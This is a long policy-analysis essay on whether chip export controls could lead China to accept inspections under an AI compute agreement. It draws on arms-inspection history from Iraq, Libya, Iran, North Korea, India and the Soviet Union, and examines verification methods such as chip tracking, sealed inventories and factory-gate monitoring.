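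American policy explains only part of Iraq's behaviour. Iraq was already hiding weapons in the spring of 1991, when the promise was new, and it concealed its biological weapons programme until 1995. American investigators who questioned Saddam after the 2003 invasion concluded that he had also wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons. But by 1998 he had little to gain from cooperating further with the inspectors.

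Another part of Iraq's history with inspectors gives the distrust view some support. Iraq complained for years that the inspectors were spies, and in early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspection teams to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

UNSCOM still supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles and about 690 tonnes of chemical agents in Iraq, and the Americans found no stockpiles of banned weapons after the invasion. So inspectors can disarm a government that obstructs them, at least if it has just lost a war and faces bombing when it refuses, but nobody could put China in that position.

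### Libya: relief that arrived

Libya made the kind of deal the leverage view describes. The United States had banned most trade with it since 1986, and the UN had imposed sanctions over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland. In March 2003, as American forces prepared to invade Iraq, Libyan officials told British intelligence that they were willing to discuss giving up their weapons programmes. After nine months of secret talks, Libya announced in December that it would give them up.

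Libya then opened the programmes to American and British experts and to the IAEA. In January 2004 an American aircraft flew about 25 tonnes of nuclear and missile equipment and documents to the United States. Washington responded in stages, allowing most trade in April 2004, ending the rest of the trade embargo that September, and restoring full diplomatic relations in 2006. Libya received most of what it had been promised, though it complained that the rewards were slow and in 2009 held up a final shipment of highly enriched uranium for about a month.

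Historians still disagree about why Libya let inspectors in. The 2003 invasion of Iraq probably frightened Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi. That October, Western governments also intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which made its nuclear programme hard to deny. But Libyan officials had offered to discuss their chemical weapons as early as 1999, and the government badly wanted foreign investment in its oil industry.

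Libya also gave up less than it appeared to, and less than China would by opening a working industry to inspectors. Libya had bought most of its nuclear equipment from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan and had never built a working enrichment plant. Kemp's research on centrifuges suggests that it lacked the institutions to build one.

In 2011 NATO aircraft supported an uprising against Gaddafi, and rebels killed him that October. North Korea's foreign ministry said the 2003 deal had been a way to disarm Libya before attacking it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, drew a similar lesson. Neither government was impartial, and the deal included no promise to protect Gaddafi from his own people. Still, other leaders probably did not ignore what happened to him. The lesson applies less to China, because an AI agreement would leave its nuclear weapons in place.

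### Iran: from constant monitoring to almost none

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme and accept much closer monitoring, and in return the United States, Russia, France, Germany, Britain and China agreed to lift sanctions. China therefore has direct experience of how such a bargain works and how it can fail.

The IAEA monitored Iran intensively. In early 2018 Yukiya Amano, then head of the agency, said its inspectors were spending 3,000 days a year in Iran, the equivalent of about eight people there every day. They had put some 2,000 tamper-proof seals on material and equipment. Their cameras took hundreds of thousands of images a day, about half of all the images the agency collected worldwide. World Nuclear News' *IAEA confirms Iranian cooperation* adds that inspectors had visited more than 190 buildings since the deal took effect and had made more than 60 "complementary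 accesses", which are visits to places that routine inspections do not cover. Amano said inspectors had been able to go everywhere they needed to and that Iran was keeping its commitments.

Sanctions alone had not produced a deal. For years the United States had insisted that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether, and Iran kept adding centrifuges. The talks moved forward in 2013, after the Obama administration signalled that it could accept a small, closely monitored enrichment programme. Under the deal, Iran got sanctions relief and kept part of its programme.

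President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and brought back American sanctions. Iran at first kept to its commitments and only later resumed prohibited activities, according to *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport, 2025). Iran began to break the limits on enrichment about a year after the withdrawal. It did not cut back inspections until February 2021, under a law passed late in 2020 that required the cuts unless sanctions were eased.

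The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places. Iran also stopped telling the agency about new nuclear facilities when it decided to build them, and barred inspectors from the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges. The agency can no longer say how many centrifuges Iran has. Inspectors shut out of China's chip factories would have the same trouble counting chips.

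Routine inspections of Iran's declared nuclear material continued until June 2025. Iran had to allow them under its older Non-Proliferation Treaty obligations, not the 2015 deal, so it had a weaker excuse for ending them. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of those obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear facilities on 22 June. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

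#### The return of UN sanctions

On 9 September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. France, Germany and Britain had already begun to restore the UN sanctions lifted under the 2015 nuclear deal, using a "snapback" procedure that no member of the Security Council could block. They offered to delay the sanctions if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. According to Davenport, Iran's foreign minister said his country had made workable proposals and suggested that Washington had stopped France from accepting a compromise.

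The sanctions returned on 28 September. They include an arms embargo, a ban on enriching uranium, asset freezes and restrictions on nuclear and missile trade (Nichols, 2025, *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme*). The threat of sanctions had probably helped to bring about the Cairo agreement, but reimposing them did not get inspectors into the bombed sites. Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution demanding information.

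American demands had also grown since 2015. The US energy secretary told the IAEA in September 2025 that Iran must completely dismantle its ability to enrich uranium. By then Iran faced heavier sanctions than in 2015, had been bombed and was being offered less.

#### A deal that put relief first

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. A memorandum signed on 17 June was supposed to end the war. Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions and let Iran sell oil immediately, according to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The United States also promised to end its naval blockade within 30 days and start work on a reconstruction package of at least $300 billion. The two sides left the nuclear details for 60 days of further talks.

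Within a week, Iran said that inspectors could not visit the main bombed sites, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran says won't allow UN inspectors at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). The memorandum had given Iran an immediate benefit without setting a date for letting inspectors in.

The relief did not last either. On 7 July projectiles hit three tankers in the Strait of Hormuz, and within hours Washington revoked the licence for Iranian oil sales, according to Associated Press' *US Revokes License that Authorized Sale of Iranian Oil* (2026). The licence was meant to run for 60 days. The memorandum expired on 17 August. Joey Hood, a former State Department official, blamed its vague drafting, which Iran could read as giving it control of the strait, according to Dominican Republic Post's *US-Iran Memorandum of Understanding expires* (2026). Inspections played little part in the collapse. A bargain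 over access can fail because of an unrelated dispute between the same governments, and China and the United States have many such disputes.

#### Where things stand in December 2026

In November Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss resuming inspections while President Trump was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. Iran also worried that information from inspections might leak, after Washington offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran may have other reasons for refusing, but this worry is reasonable, because an air force could use a report of the uranium's location to choose its targets.

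The IAEA cannot account for 440.9 kilograms of Iran's uranium enriched to as much as 60%, enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors should normally check such material every month but have not done so for a year and a half, as the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained in a statement quoted in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). In the latest quarter, inspectors visited only the undamaged nuclear power plant at Bushehr.

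The four governments say that nothing technical prevents inspectors from returning. The IAEA's June report supports them, since ten declared facilities away from Bushehr had escaped the 2025 strikes and inspectors had no access to those either. Iran's envoy replied that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The two positions are compatible, because the attacks gave Iran a real reason to shut inspectors out, and shutting them out also hides whatever it is doing now. Satellite images show regular traffic near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran is thought to keep the uranium, according to Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

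Mediators from Qatar have drafted a deal in which the United States would lift its blockade and unfreeze some Iranian money in exchange for Iran letting inspectors into the bombed sites. Xinhua reported on 5 December that Iran was studying the draft and that the White House had not responded. Trump said in November that the United States did not need a deal. According to Ravid (2026), in *Scoop*, no direct talks are planned, mainly because Iran insists on preconditions.

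Iran is the best evidence for the leverage view and also the clearest warning about it. Sanctions and a believable offer of relief led Iran to accept some of the closest monitoring any country has agreed to. When the United States kept up the pressure but withdrew the offer, Iran gradually took away the inspectors' access.

### North Korea: the samples

North Korea let inspectors watch a closed reactor but would not let anyone find out what it had produced. In 2007 it agreed in talks with the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea to shut down and disable its plutonium reactor at Yongbyon and to declare all its nuclear programmes. In return it would get fuel oil and be taken off the US list of state sponsors of terrorism. IAEA inspectors returned that July. In 2008 North Korea handed over about 18,000 pages of operating records and blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front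 of television cameras.

The agreement did not say how anyone would check the declaration. Washington asked for a written protocol that included sampling, which means taking small pieces of material from a site for laboratory analysis. Samples from a reactor's core and its waste can show roughly how much plutonium it has made. North Korea knew this because in 1992 the IAEA had analysed samples from Yongbyon and found that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted, which led to a crisis the next year.

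North Korea objected that the United States was adding a new condition. When the United States delayed removing it from the terrorism list, North Korea stopped disabling its reactor and barred inspectors from the plant where it separated plutonium. An American envoy went to Pyongyang in early October and came back with a partly oral understanding that experts could take samples. The United States removed North Korea from the list on 11 October. A month later, North Korea said it had agreed only to site visits, a review of documents and interviews with technical staff. Talks in Beijing that December failed to produce a written protocol. In April 2009, after the Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch, North Korea expelled the remaining inspectors, and it tested a nuclear weapon the next month.

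Each side could accuse the other of breaking the deal. The Americans had granted their main reward in return for a promise they could not show anyone, and the North Koreans had been asked for more than the 2007 text required.

Better drafting probably would not have saved the agreement. If North Korea was willing to destroy a cooling tower but not to hand over a few grams of graphite, it was probably protecting the information in the graphite. With a clear text, Washington would have discovered this before it granted the reward. Similarly, in talks on computing power, China might let inspectors count the chips in a data centre but refuse to let them examine the records of what the chips had been doing.

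### India: the nearest match

India is the most useful comparison because it was large and technically capable, spent three decades under a technology embargo, and built its own industry in response. It had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considered unfair for letting five countries keep nuclear weapons while forbidding them to everyone else. Su and Jia make a similar complaint about how the treaty treats latecomers.

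In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada cut off nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export controls. A 1978 American law stopped nuclear exports to any country that did not let inspectors into all its nuclear sites. The suppliers' group adopted the same rule in 1992.

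Unlike the chip controls, this denial came with a clear demand, which India refused for three decades. It learned to build its own heavy-water reactors, and in 1998 it tested nuclear weapons. But the embargo held India back. It had planned to have 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000 and had less than 3,000. By 2008 its mines could not supply enough uranium, and its reactors were running at about half capacity.

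#### What India opened and what it kept closed

The bargain began with a joint statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh in July 2005. India would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and open the civilian ones to IAEA inspectors. In exchange, the United States would change its law and persuade other nuclear suppliers to let India buy fuel and reactors.

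India chose which facilities counted as civilian and would be open to inspectors. In March 2006 it listed 14 of the 22 power reactors it was running or building. Six of the 14 came from foreign suppliers and were already covered by inspection agreements. India had built the other eight itself and had never let inspectors into them. The eight reactors left off the list stayed closed, as did India's weapons facilities and its fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they use. The head of India's atomic energy commission had publicly opposed opening the breeders, the Indian technology he most wanted to protect.

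India was also careful to have the suppliers' group lift its ban before the new inspections began. The group lifted the ban in September 2008, the inspection agreement took effect in May 2009, and India brought the reactors under inspection in stages until 2014. The agreement allows India to take unspecified "corrective measures" if foreign fuel supplies are interrupted. The communist allies of Singh's government thought the deal tied India too closely to Washington and withdrew their support, but the government survived a confidence vote in July 2008 by 275 to 256.

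India got the access it was promised. It bought uranium from Russia, France and Kazakhstan, and later from Canada, which had supplied the reactor that started the dispute. Within a few years, India's reactors were running at far higher capacity. American companies gained less than they had hoped, partly because a 2010 Indian law made suppliers potentially liable for accidents. India still allowed inspections, because getting fuel mattered more to it than who sold it.

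#### How far the comparison goes

The eight Indian-built reactors are the most encouraging precedent here for inspecting Chinese-made chips. China has let American officials check only goods that came from the United States. For decades, India similarly allowed inspectors at its imported reactors but not at the ones it built. It changed that rule because its own reactors needed foreign uranium, and the sellers required inspectors wherever that uranium went. For China, the equivalent of uranium would be chipmaking tools or high-bandwidth memory, not finished H200s.

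Denial also has different effects over thirty years than over five. It did not stop India from building nuclear weapons, and India accepted the inspections only after it had them. Much of the American motive was also strategic. The Bush administration wanted India as a partner, partly to balance China, and was prepared to change a policy that had not achieved its aim. The United States has no similar reason to offer China generous terms.

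The deal was acceptable to India because it exempted some reactors from inspection, but a similar exemption would be a serious weakness in an AI agreement. Critics pointed out that imported uranium for civilian reactors freed India's own uranium for bombs. Chips are also easier to move than reactors, and an exempt data centre could train the very model that the agreement banned. India kept 8 of its 22 reactors closed to inspectors. If China exempted the same share of its roughly two million H100-equivalents, about 730,000 would go uninspected, enough for 14 projects of 50,000 each. To be worth having, an AI agreement would need a much smaller exemption or some way to check the exempt sites without revealing their work.

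### The Soviet Union: inspectors without technology

For most of the Cold War the Soviet Union rejected inspections on its territory as spying. It changed its position in 1986, while the United States and its allies were still restricting sales of advanced technology to it through a committee called CoCom.

The change began with conventional forces. In September 1986 the Soviet Union and 34 other states agreed in Stockholm to let one another inspect military exercises on their territory. A state could not refuse an inspection and had to admit the inspectors within 36 hours of a request, but it had to accept only three inspections a year. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987. That December the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles that led to the permanent posts at Votkinsk and Magna.

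In return for admitting inspectors, Moscow got inspections of American sites and the removal of American missiles in West Germany that could have reached Soviet territory within minutes. Mikhail Gorbachev also wanted to cut military spending and needed better relations with the West to do it. Moscow did not get computers or machine tools. Export controls became a sharper issue in 1987, when it emerged that a Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian company had sold the Soviet Union machines for making quieter submarine propellers. Congress punished Toshiba the following year.

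The embargo therefore neither secured nor prevented the inspections, as the other-causes view would predict. It may have contributed indirectly, since falling behind in technology was one of the problems that made Gorbachev want reform. But the same embargo had been in place for more than three decades under leaders who refused inspectors.

Governments find it easier to ask for intrusive inspections when they expect the other country to refuse. Washington had called for the right to inspect suspicious sites almost anywhere at short notice. When Moscow appeared ready to agree, American intelligence agencies and defence companies realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right, and Washington narrowed its proposal.

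### What the cases have in common

| Country | What others withheld | Inspections it accepted | Was relief clear, and did it arrive? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 to 1998 | Almost all trade | Any site, after military defeat | Clear at first, then undermined | Iraq ended cooperation |
| Libya, 2003 to 2006 | American trade and recognition | Open access to programmes it was giving up | Clear, and mostly delivered | Disarmament, then Gaddafi's overthrow in 2011 |
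| Iran, since 2015 | Oil sales, banking and other trade | Intensive monitoring | Clear, and delivered until 2018 | Access shrank in 2021 and nearly ended in 2025 |
| North Korea, 2007 to 2009 | Trade, aid and removal from the terrorism list | Monitoring of a closed reactor, without agreed sampling | Partly delivered, on disputed terms | North Korea expelled inspectors |
| India, 2005 to 2014 | Nuclear fuel and technology | Civilian reactors only | Clear, and delivered | Inspections continue |
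| Soviet Union, 1986 to 1987 | Advanced Western technology | Exercises and missile sites, on both sides | No technology relief offered | Missile inspections ran until 2001 |

How much a country was denied did not reliably predict how much inspection it accepted. Iraq suffered most and cooperated least willingly, and Iran gave inspectors more access in 2015 than it does now under heavier pressure. The governments that chose to let inspectors in expected a specific benefit. Access lasted longest in India and the Soviet Union, where the other side also kept delivering that benefit. This fits the view that denial creates leverage but that the offer matters at least as much, so the value of any chip deal depends heavily on whether China could believe the American promise.

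The cases in the table are less encouraging about how much a country will open to inspection. None of the six countries opened a military programme that it planned to keep and expand. Libya was giving up its programmes, and the Soviet missiles were due to be destroyed. Iran said it had no weapons programme, and India kept its weapons programme out of the deal. An agreement covering all of China's AI chips would require China to give access to computing power that its army may be using and that it intends to increase.

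Six cases can't support a much stronger conclusion than this. They are well known because something dramatic happened in them, and choosing different cases could change the conclusion. Pakistan, for instance, also faced a nuclear embargo and built its own weapons, but it never got an offer like India's. The cases also differ in so many ways that nobody can separate the effect of a broken promise from that of a war or a new leader. Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea were far weaker than China, and most of them faced sanctions on their whole economies, not on one industry. Only India and the Soviet Union resemble China in size and technical ability, and they support different conclusions, because India opened its own reactors to get foreign supplies while the Soviet Union opened its missile sites without getting any.

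## Whether inspections would expose what China wants hidden

Before the Soviet Union opened its missile sites to American inspectors, the two governments found a way to check for banned missiles while revealing little else. China would need a similar method for its chips. In the inequality *pA + R > E + S*, *E* is the harm China expects from what inspectors learn. For Chinese-made chips, that expected harm may be the largest obstacle to a deal.

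In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this kind of harm explains why states so seldom limit their weapons. Arms races are expensive, and both sides would usually be better off with an agreement. Inspections let a state prove that it is not secretly cheating, the fear people often blame for the lack of agreements, but they also reveal other things. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

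### How much openness a deal can stand

In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement is possible only if inspectors can have enough access to deter cheating without learning too much about the inspected state. If they learn too much, their government will do better by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal.

The minimum comes from a comparison that a potential cheater would make. Leaving out the discount for future benefits, the cheater stays honest if

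*(chance that cheating comes to light) × (most the deal can offer) ≥ (expected gain from cheating) − (cost of cheating)*

Suppose a deal can offer China benefits worth 10. A forbidden AI system would be worth 60, but a secret attempt to build one costs 1 and has only a one-in-ten chance of success. Cheating therefore has an expected value of 6 − 1 = 5, and China will be deterred only if cheating comes to light at least half the time. In the model, a successful attempt always becomes known, which covers 10% of cases, so inspectors must catch about 44% of the failed attempts. If American intelligence would catch only 20% of those by itself, China has to open up further. The deal works if China can safely allow a detection rate of 60%, but not if its limit is 30%. A secretly trained system might stay secret even if it succeeded, and inspectors would then need to catch half of all attempts.

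In the model, if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could allow more access until detection was almost certain. This suggests that the enormous value of winning an AI race would not by itself rule out an agreement. But the model assumes that enough access makes cheating visible, and the tools for checking what chips are computing cannot yet expose cheating by a capable state.

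In Coe and Vaynman's model, an "attack" can be sanctions, covert action or a military build-up as well as a war. For Chinese chips, it would probably be a new export control, sanctions on a supplier or a cyber operation against a data centre. Each would do much less harm than an air strike but would be easier for Washington to carry out. Exploiting what inspectors learn ends the agreement in the model, but in practice BIS could add one obscure Chinese toolmaker to the Entity List and say that the agreement was unaffected. China would therefore tolerate less openness unless the deal treated such a step as a breach.

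The problem is worst where inspectors would have to look near other secrets. In Iraq, the office that hid the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning about his security. Coe and Vaynman think this explains Iraq's obstruction better than a wish to deter Iran does. China has a similar difficulty with chip factories. They are large and few, so they are the easiest place to count chips, but they also contain the information American export officials most want.

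*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 military technologies and finds almost no agreements on those that both look the same in civilian and military use and are spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into this "dead zone". States did accept intrusive nuclear inspections, because inspecting a civilian reactor reveals little about the rest of a country's military power.

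Counting chips avoids part of this difficulty because an inspector can recognise an AI chip without knowing who uses it or for what. Chips are therefore more like aircraft or armoured vehicles, which are also widespread but easy to identify. States have limited such weapons by relying on intelligence or tightly restricted inspections. Under the Korean armistice, for example, inspectors could count weapons only at designated ports of entry. But checking what the chips are computing would still be in the dead zone.

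### What each check would reveal

End-use checks cover goods from the United States, so they would reveal little about Chinese-made chips. Other checks would reveal progressively more.

| Check on Chinese-made chips | What else it could reveal | How Washington could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Location reports | How many chips are switched on, and roughly where | Estimate output and spot unusual clusters |
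| Declared inventory | Stockpiles and buyers, including military ones | Sanction the buyers |
| Data-centre inspection | Smuggled chips and parts, and the layout of power and networks | Pursue smugglers or plan a cyber operation |
| Checks on computing | What customers run, and how efficiently | Judge how advanced Chinese models are |
| Factory inspection | Yield, foreign tools, spare parts and suppliers | Choose the next tool or supplier to restrict |

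Even a small sample of serial numbers can reveal a country's output. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians used the numbers on captured German tanks to estimate production. They estimated 327 tanks for August 1942, while conventional intelligence had suggested about 1,550. German records later showed 342. If a factory numbers its products in order and an inspector sees a random sample of *k* products, the highest numbered *m*, the usual estimate of the total is *m + m/k − 1*. An inspector who saw 20 chips, the highest numbered 380,000, would estimate that the factory had made about 399,000. China could prevent this by giving its chips random identifiers, but a complete inventory would still reveal the total.

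Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, is harder to protect. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers, each with room for 80 AI processors, and ships 320,000 processors. Inspectors who know both figures can calculate a yield of 40%. But unless they also know how many processors were defective, they can't tell whether the other 480,000 were scrapped or secretly diverted. Inspectors therefore can't rule out cheating without learning the true yield, which Washington could use to judge how well Chinese chipmaking is going.

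A list of China's foreign tools and who repairs them would be even easier to use against China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) says that under the MATCH Act, foreign firms would need American permission to service restricted tools there. The list would help officials decide which requests to refuse.

Foreign-made processor parts are sensitive for the same reason. A treaty body would need to know about any that Huawei still obtained, as it once did from TSMC, because a count of Chinese factory output would miss them, but reporting them honestly could end the supply.

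### Hiding weakness and hiding strength

A state that isn't hiding anything forbidden may still refuse inspections because they would reveal how weak it is. Between the world wars, France wanted intrusive inspections as part of any limit on armies and air forces. Britain resisted, partly because inspectors would have found its stocks of war material dangerously low, which its navy minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". Coe and Vaynman explain that if the French had seen this, they might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend them.

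China could similarly worry about revealing low yields, ageing foreign machines and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Washington would learn from evidence of these problems that its controls were working and where to tighten them. The evidence would also weaken China in trade talks, because Beijing can turn down H200s more convincingly if American officials are unsure how badly it needs them.

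China may also want to hide strength. If its factories made far more AI chips than Washington believed, an accurate count could prompt new restrictions before China was ready for them. But China does not hide every success. Huawei publishes the expected performance of its future chips years in advance, though it is much less open about how many it can make and whose equipment it uses. A verifier would need to know at least how many it can make.

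Chip denial makes it riskier for China to disclose what equipment its chip factories use and what yields they achieve. Revealing a Dutch machine in a Shanghai factory, or a high yield, could lead to a new restriction. Without the controls, the machine would be an ordinary purchase and the yield would help attract customers. This is good support for the distrust view, at least for factories.

Denying China chips could make inspections more harmful to it for some years and less harmful later. Inspections threaten China most while its industry depends on foreign machines and parts that the United States can still block. If China eventually made its own, inspectors would find fewer weaknesses for the United States to exploit. By then, China would also have less need of anything the United States could offer.

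China would want to conceal military customers, however, with or without chip controls. The chips that an AI agreement most needs to cover may be the ones whose secrecy depends least on chip policy, as the other-causes view predicts.

Disclosure can also help the state that discloses. According to Vaynman and Volpe, West German officials recognised in the 1960s that nuclear inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack by letting it confirm that they were not building a bomb. China might benefit similarly if Washington were overestimating Huawei's chip output. But a low count could just as easily persuade Washington to keep its export controls, since it would suggest that they were working.

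### The dispute over tracking imported chips

Beijing has already objected to location checks on chips, one of the least revealing forms of verification. In May 2025, American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act to address reports that smugglers were taking restricted chips into China. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that the House version would require companies such as Nvidia to include location-checking technology in their chips before exporting them.

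On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip and to supply documents. The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted tracking in exported chips, and that American AI experts had called Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no evidence of one at the time.

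#### What was the summons for?

Beijing had some reason to worry about security, since a secret function that could locate or disable thousands of chips would be a serious risk to any country that relied on them. Location checks also worried some American critics. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argued that the checks could make chips less secure for the United States and its allies.

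The regulator was also probably right that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, later said Nvidia staff had privately told him they could do it. Nvidia's industry association, however, had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

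But being able to add tracking to chips does not mean Nvidia hid a shutdown switch in the H20. The bill was not law, and a location check that times a chip's replies can work without being able to turn the chip off. Beijing's later behaviour also suggests it did not consider Nvidia chips generally unsafe. It let in tens of thousands of H200s in 2026 and reportedly favoured using them for training, which is some of the most valuable work Chinese AI companies do.

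The summons could instead have been a bargaining move. It came about two weeks after Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume, and in the same week as trade talks in Stockholm. An accusation against the H20 could help China ask for a better chip. However, Beijing kept restricting imports after Washington offered the much stronger H200, so wanting better chips can explain only part of its behaviour.

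Support for Chinese chipmakers explains more of what followed. Officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 and later wanted them to use Chinese chips for inference, where Huawei could compete more easily. A security warning helped to justify that policy, and the regulator could make buyers nervous without proving that the H20 was dangerous.

Beijing probably had more than one of these motives. Even if officials exaggerated the security objection in 2025, it still matters for an AI agreement, because they could raise it again whenever the United States controlled the tracking system, and it would be hard to disprove. The objection would be weaker if both countries had examined the system and it ran on Huawei chips with Chinese keys.

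#### Where the bill stands

The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December 2026. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach it and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill. Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. One advocate of AI regulation put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

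The bill now seems more flexible than the version before the summons. Newsroom America describes a draft that would let companies verify a chip's location through signals from the chip, site inspections or their own written assurances. Written assurances would reveal the least to Washington but would also be the easiest to fake.

Nvidia has begun introducing tracking anyway. On 30 November it said that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for American audits. Chinese companies that rent chips abroad may therefore encounter tracking before Congress requires it.

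When Beijing responded in July 2026 to reports that the three bills would join the defence package, it complained about trade and did not repeat the allegation about backdoors. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes an embassy spokesperson telling Washington to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. The statement covered all three bills, so it is weak evidence of Beijing's view of tracking alone, but it suggests that security was not always Beijing's main complaint.

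### Checks that reveal less

Mutual inspections are the simplest answer to China's fear of exposure, but they only partly solve the problem. They would give Washington something to lose, because if American inspectors leaked what they saw in Shanghai, China could end inspections of its own sites or use what its inspectors had learned in Texas. But the exposure would be unequal. American officials could use a list of Chinese factory tools to block spare parts for them, while China has no comparable control over the supply of most equipment in American data centres. Coe and Vaynman find that the conflict between openness and security remains when both sides arm and inspect each other.

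#### Keeping inspectors at the gate

The treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a better model for chip factories. American inspectors stationed outside the Soviet plant at Votkinsk could use a sensor to tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without learning the design of the permitted ones.

A chip agreement could similarly put inspectors outside a plant where Chinese companies assemble finished AI chips, to count and tag each chip as it leaves. The inspectors would learn the plant's output but not its yield, and would not need to see its machines. If every exit had a monitor, they would also not need to know how many defective chips stayed inside. They would not find a secret production line elsewhere this way, so the other side would still need intelligence about undeclared plants.

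An international inspectorate could limit disclosure further by telling member governments only whether China was complying, which would keep the count from BIS. But China would have to believe that no inspector was also working for American intelligence, and Iraq's experience gives it good reason to doubt that.

#### Sealing the list

Cryptography would let China commit to an inventory of its chips without handing it over. China would turn each chip's record into a sealed code and give the codes to inspectors, who could not read a record until China opened it. If China later altered a record, it would no longer match its code. Inspectors would choose some of the codes at random, and China would reveal only those records and show the inspectors the corresponding chips.

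If 1% of the records were false, opening 300 at random would catch at least one false record about 95% of the time. If inspectors found a chip outside that sample, they could ask China to prove that its record was in the sealed list. The method would conceal most owners and locations, but inspectors could infer the size of the declared stock from the number of codes unless China added dummy entries. It would not detect undeclared chips that inspectors never came across.

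#### Checking work without reading it

Checks on computing need more elaborate equipment. Both governments would examine the network taps before installation to help keep the data confidential. The taps would send encrypted recordings to a small, sealed group of computers, which would re-run samples of the declared work and report only whether the results matched. Nobody on the American side would see the Chinese model or its training data.

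These devices were not ready in July 2025, when Baker and colleagues described them. Engineers still had to build suitable network taps and sealed computers, and find a reliable way to show that a cluster had run only the declared work. The most secure versions would also need new hardware beside the AI chips. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that one type of secure add-on processor could be ready for existing chips in less than two years, but that most verification methods would take years of research.

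None of these designs is on Avellar and Grunewald's September 2026 list of ten methods they thought could be working within about a year. The list was for export enforcement rather than a treaty, but the omission suggests that equipment for confidential checks on computing is still some way from ready.

Most of the verification methods that are ready to use could expose information China wants hidden. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as established and highly effective, but invasive. Interviews could also reveal too much, because an engineer who knows how many chips a factory makes may also know its yield. The main exception is checking where chips are by timing their responses to a signal. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as not invasive, but Huawei's chips would need security features that American experts could trust.

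A deal in the next year or two would therefore have to protect Chinese secrets mainly by restricting where inspectors can go. Better technology could later replace some of those restrictions if both countries helped design it. A device built only by Americans would invite the same accusation Beijing made against the H20.

### What China has accepted when the rules bind everyone

China has let international inspectors into its factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and gives an international organisation the right to inspect members' chemical plants. China signed the treaty in January 1993 and ratified it in April 1997. It declared its former weapons production sites and has since received hundreds of inspections.

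China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention despite a serious dispute with Washington. In the summer of 1993, the United States accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Saudi and Chinese officials searched the ship with advice from American experts and found none, but the United States refused to apologise. Washington also imposed missile sanctions on China that August. China's later ratification of the convention is good evidence that neither distrust nor technology sanctions make it reject every inspection.

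The Chemical Weapons Convention contains protections that would be useful in a chip agreement. When another member requests a special inspection, the inspected government can cover equipment, remove sensitive papers, turn off computers, and limit sample analysis to whether banned chemicals are present. Vaynman and Volpe point out that such rules were partly a response to the chemical industry, which wanted to protect trade secrets. A chip agreement might likewise let a factory cover its machines while inspectors looked for an undeclared exit.

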